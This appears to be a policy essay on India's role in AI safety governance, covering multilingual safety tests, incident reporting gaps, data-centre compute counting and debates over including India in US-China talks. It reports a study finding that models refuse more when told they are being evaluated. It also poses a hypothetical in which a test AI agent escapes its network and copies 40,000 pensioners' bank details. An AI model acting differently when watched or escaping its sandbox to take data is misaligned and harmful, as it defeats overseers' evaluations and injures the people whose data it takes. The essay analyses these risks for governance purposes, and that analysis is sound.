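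A prompt received the same label in all twelve languages only 12.8% of the time. This measure is very strict, since a refusal in Odia and safe answers in the other eleven languages would count as inconsistent. The share of unsafe answers is a better guide to the danger. It varied widely between models, reaching 49.5% for an older Chinese model.

Models may also behave better when they detect that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) examines this in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and English. Four open-weight models, including one from the Indian company Sarvam, received 199 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones. Each request came with one of five introductions. The plainest only called the model a helpful assistant, while the most explicit announced a formal safety evaluation.

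| Change when the model was told of a safety evaluation | Indian languages | English |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful requests | +14.4 points | +10.6 points |
| Refusals of harmless requests | +4.5 points | +1.1 points |

When the test was announced, the models refused harmful requests in the Indian languages as often as in English. Without the announcement, they refused less often in the Indian languages, so an evaluator who made the test obvious could wrongly conclude that the languages were equally safe. Real tests are seldom so obvious, but refusals also rose by 4.6 points when the introduction said that a safety team would review the logs rather than that the logs were for improving the product.

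One way to narrow the gap is to train a separate safety classifier for each language, as *IndicGuard* (2026) did for ten South Asian languages. These classifiers judged users' prompts correctly about 84–85% of the time, nearly matching the English version's 86%, but each still got roughly one prompt in six wrong.

The Canadian testers suggested filtering prompts before they reach an agent. They tried a small classifier, which flagged 99% of the Telugu fraud prompts and 96.5% of the privacy ones. It was far too strict on the full set, because about two-thirds of the privacy tasks began with a harmless request from the user.

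These studies show gaps in the models they tested. Most of those models were small or well behind the frontier, so it is conjecture that the best models of December 2026 have gaps as large. It is also uncertain how much India's absence contributes. Singapore and Canada managed to test Hindi and Telugu, and Garg and colleagues, who work at BITS Pilani in India, did not need a seat in the network to do their study. An Indian member could still supply several reviewers per language and add languages such as Marathi and Bengali to the joint tests. It could also write prompts about Indian payment fraud instead of translating Kenyan ones.

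### An AI agent in an Indian pension system

Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased AI agent. On Monday the agent escapes its test network, breaks into a pension portal run by an Indian state, and copies the bank details of 40,000 pensioners. On Thursday a company engineer discovers the break-in while reading the logs. The existing rules then work as follows.

1. Under the White House accord, the company's internal team reports the failure to an independent committee of its board, and an outside auditor may examine it. The accord is voluntary, and its four layers of control do not include telling the victim or any government.
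2. If the US government finds out, it can use its new incident channel to tell Beijing, but neither government has promised to warn a third country.
3. The company may have to report to the EU's AI Office, but the AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. Stolen records in India may not qualify. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the company could argue that it owes Brussels nothing. Even if it did report, the AI Office would have no duty to tell India.
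4. Under Indian law, the state agency must report the break-in to the computer emergency team, CERT-In, within six hours of noticing it. If nobody notices, the six hours never start.
5. CERT-In has said that its reporting rules also cover foreign companies that serve Indian users, so the American company arguably has to report as well. But India could hardly enforce this without first learning of the incident from somebody else.

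If the agency's staff notice the break-in on Tuesday, CERT-In will probably trace it to a rented server. It will not know that an AI agent was responsible, or whether the agent is still running. It can ask American officials for help, and they may well give it, but neither the accord nor the channel obliges them to. If the staff notice nothing, the required reporting may go no further than the company's board.

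The company might warn India anyway, because OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents this year and staying silent would look very bad if the story came out later. The rules do have a gap, but there is no public case of an Indian agency being harmed by it.

Australia has a member institute in the network, but these rules give it no more right to a warning than India, so India's absence is only part of the cause. A general duty to notify any country whose systems an agent has entered would protect both countries. India could propose this duty without asking to join the US-China talks.

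### Data centres that an agreement might have to count

Some proposed limits on AI would cap the compute developers can use to train a model. To check compliance, inspectors would need to know where large clusters of chips are, how much electricity they use and what they are running. Otherwise, a developer could move a forbidden training run to a country outside the agreement.

India may soon have sites large enough for this to matter. Google's hub in Visakhapatnam is meant to reach a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. OpenAI has chosen the Tata Group as an infrastructure partner in India, starting with 100 megawatts that could grow to a gigawatt. Reliance, Adani and G42 also have plans, though companies often build less than they announce and take longer to do it.

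A one-gigawatt site can power around 600,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, the site would perform roughly 2 × 10^25 a day. A training run there could pass the EU's threshold for systemic risk in half a day. A run of 10^28 operations, the cap in one Indian proposal, would take about sixteen months, or less with newer chips.

The United States could count some of this compute on its own. Most of the chips are American, so it could make reporting a condition of export, and it already has legal power over Google and OpenAI. But foreign inspectors could not enter an Indian site without India's permission, and an Indian owner such as Reliance answers first to Indian regulators.

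This problem is hypothetical, because no international agreement involves counting compute yet. The United States and China also hold most of the world's compute, so an agreement between them would leave out little of it today. It would leave out more if the Indian projects go ahead as planned.

### Do states obey rules they did not write?

India's record gives only limited support to the common argument that governments will ignore rules made without them. India took part in the talks on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and still refused to sign it.

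India has sometimes followed international rules that it had no part in writing. The Reserve Bank of India introduced the Basel standards, which set how much capital banks must hold, in 1992, although India did not join the committee that writes them until 2009. Indian banks wanted to do business abroad, and following the standards helped foreign banks to trust them. In 2005 India agreed to follow nuclear export guidelines that other countries had written, in return for access to fuel and reactors.

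In these cases India seems to have cared more about what it would gain, and whether the terms were equal, than about who wrote them. India might comply with an AI agreement written by others if it offered reliable access to tested models. An agreement that restricted India and offered nothing in return would probably fail, and a seat in the negotiations would help mainly by letting India change those terms. This pattern comes from one country's record and has not yet been tested on AI rules.

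### What Kumar and Vashistha want changed

Ajay Kumar argues in his Business Standard column *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026) that India should stop being a bystander (*ahimsa* means non-violence). He sees danger both in superintelligence itself and in its concentration in two countries. He doubts that either country will slow down alone, since the other might then pull ahead.

His main proposal is for India to write rules based on capability thresholds, much as biosafety levels require stricter laboratory precautions for Ebola than for harmless yeast. A developer would need stronger evidence of safety before releasing a more autonomous model. Regulators would keep reassessing models after release, because a model might gain new abilities. He gives the example of a customer-service system that becomes able to find and correct a company's mistakes on its own. Regulators would also have authority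 to act quickly when they discover a new risk, as aviation regulators do.

Kumar wants the IndiaAI Mission to pay for the testing this would require. He also wants India to bring together states outside the US-China axis to share information, verify technical claims and agree on common safeguards, and to press Washington and Beijing to accept global principles.

The thresholds are a good idea, and India partly committed to them at Seoul in 2024. They would also give Indian diplomats something specific to offer. But India's safety programme is currently too small to enforce them. A new group of states would duplicate much of what the network of safety institutes does, and joining the network would be quicker.

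Kumar argues for including outsiders mainly on grounds of fairness. He writes that the two powers "cannot write the rules for everyone", because everyone will bear the consequences. That is a good moral reason to consult India, but Kumar does not show that consulting it would make the rules work better.

Vashistha, who leads the Cornell Global AI Initiative, is more concerned with the race itself. According to a summary by Newsroom America, he argues in his essay that the rivalry concentrates computing power, data centres and research, and leaves billions of people with little say over the technology. The concentration is well documented, but it is harder to show that the rivalry caused it, since the leading companies would probably have gathered near capital and skilled engineers anyway. If he is right, a seat for India would solve only part of the problem, because India would still depend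 on the two rivals for chips, models and research.

### The case for negotiating without India

India cannot stop anyone from training a frontier model. The American and Chinese governments have much more power over the leading developers. Preventing a dangerous training run next year would require those two governments to agree, and India's signature would add almost nothing.

Including India could also do harm by delaying an agreement. India would reasonably ask for chips and guaranteed access to models in return for its support, and other countries would then make their own demands. Two governments that already distrust each other would have to settle all these demands before limiting anything. When developers release much stronger models every few months, a two-year delay could make an agreement useless.

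The 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests is some evidence that negotiations among a few countries can work. After years of wider negotiations had stalled, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took less than two weeks in July 1963 to agree to ban tests everywhere except underground. More than a hundred countries later joined. India, whose prime minister had called for a halt to testing in 1954, signed within days of the treaty's completion.

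India might also weaken the text of an agreement, as its record at the New Delhi summit and in the talks on autonomous weapons suggests. If the agreement needed India's consent, negotiators might have to remove the clauses that made it useful.

This case is convincing for limits on training. The risk of dilution is real too, though it is still a prediction, and the United States has resisted strong texts at least as often as India has. The 1963 treaty was also limited, because France and China stayed outside it and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. An outsider can most damage a narrow agreement when it has the forbidden capability itself, and India has no frontier model. Its data centres could change that within a few years, so an agreement made now should leave room for India to join later.

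Testing and incident warnings are a much weaker reason to give India a say in setting limits on AI. India could help test models in Marathi without having a vote on how large they may be, and an email would be enough to warn CERT-In that an AI agent had entered a pension portal.
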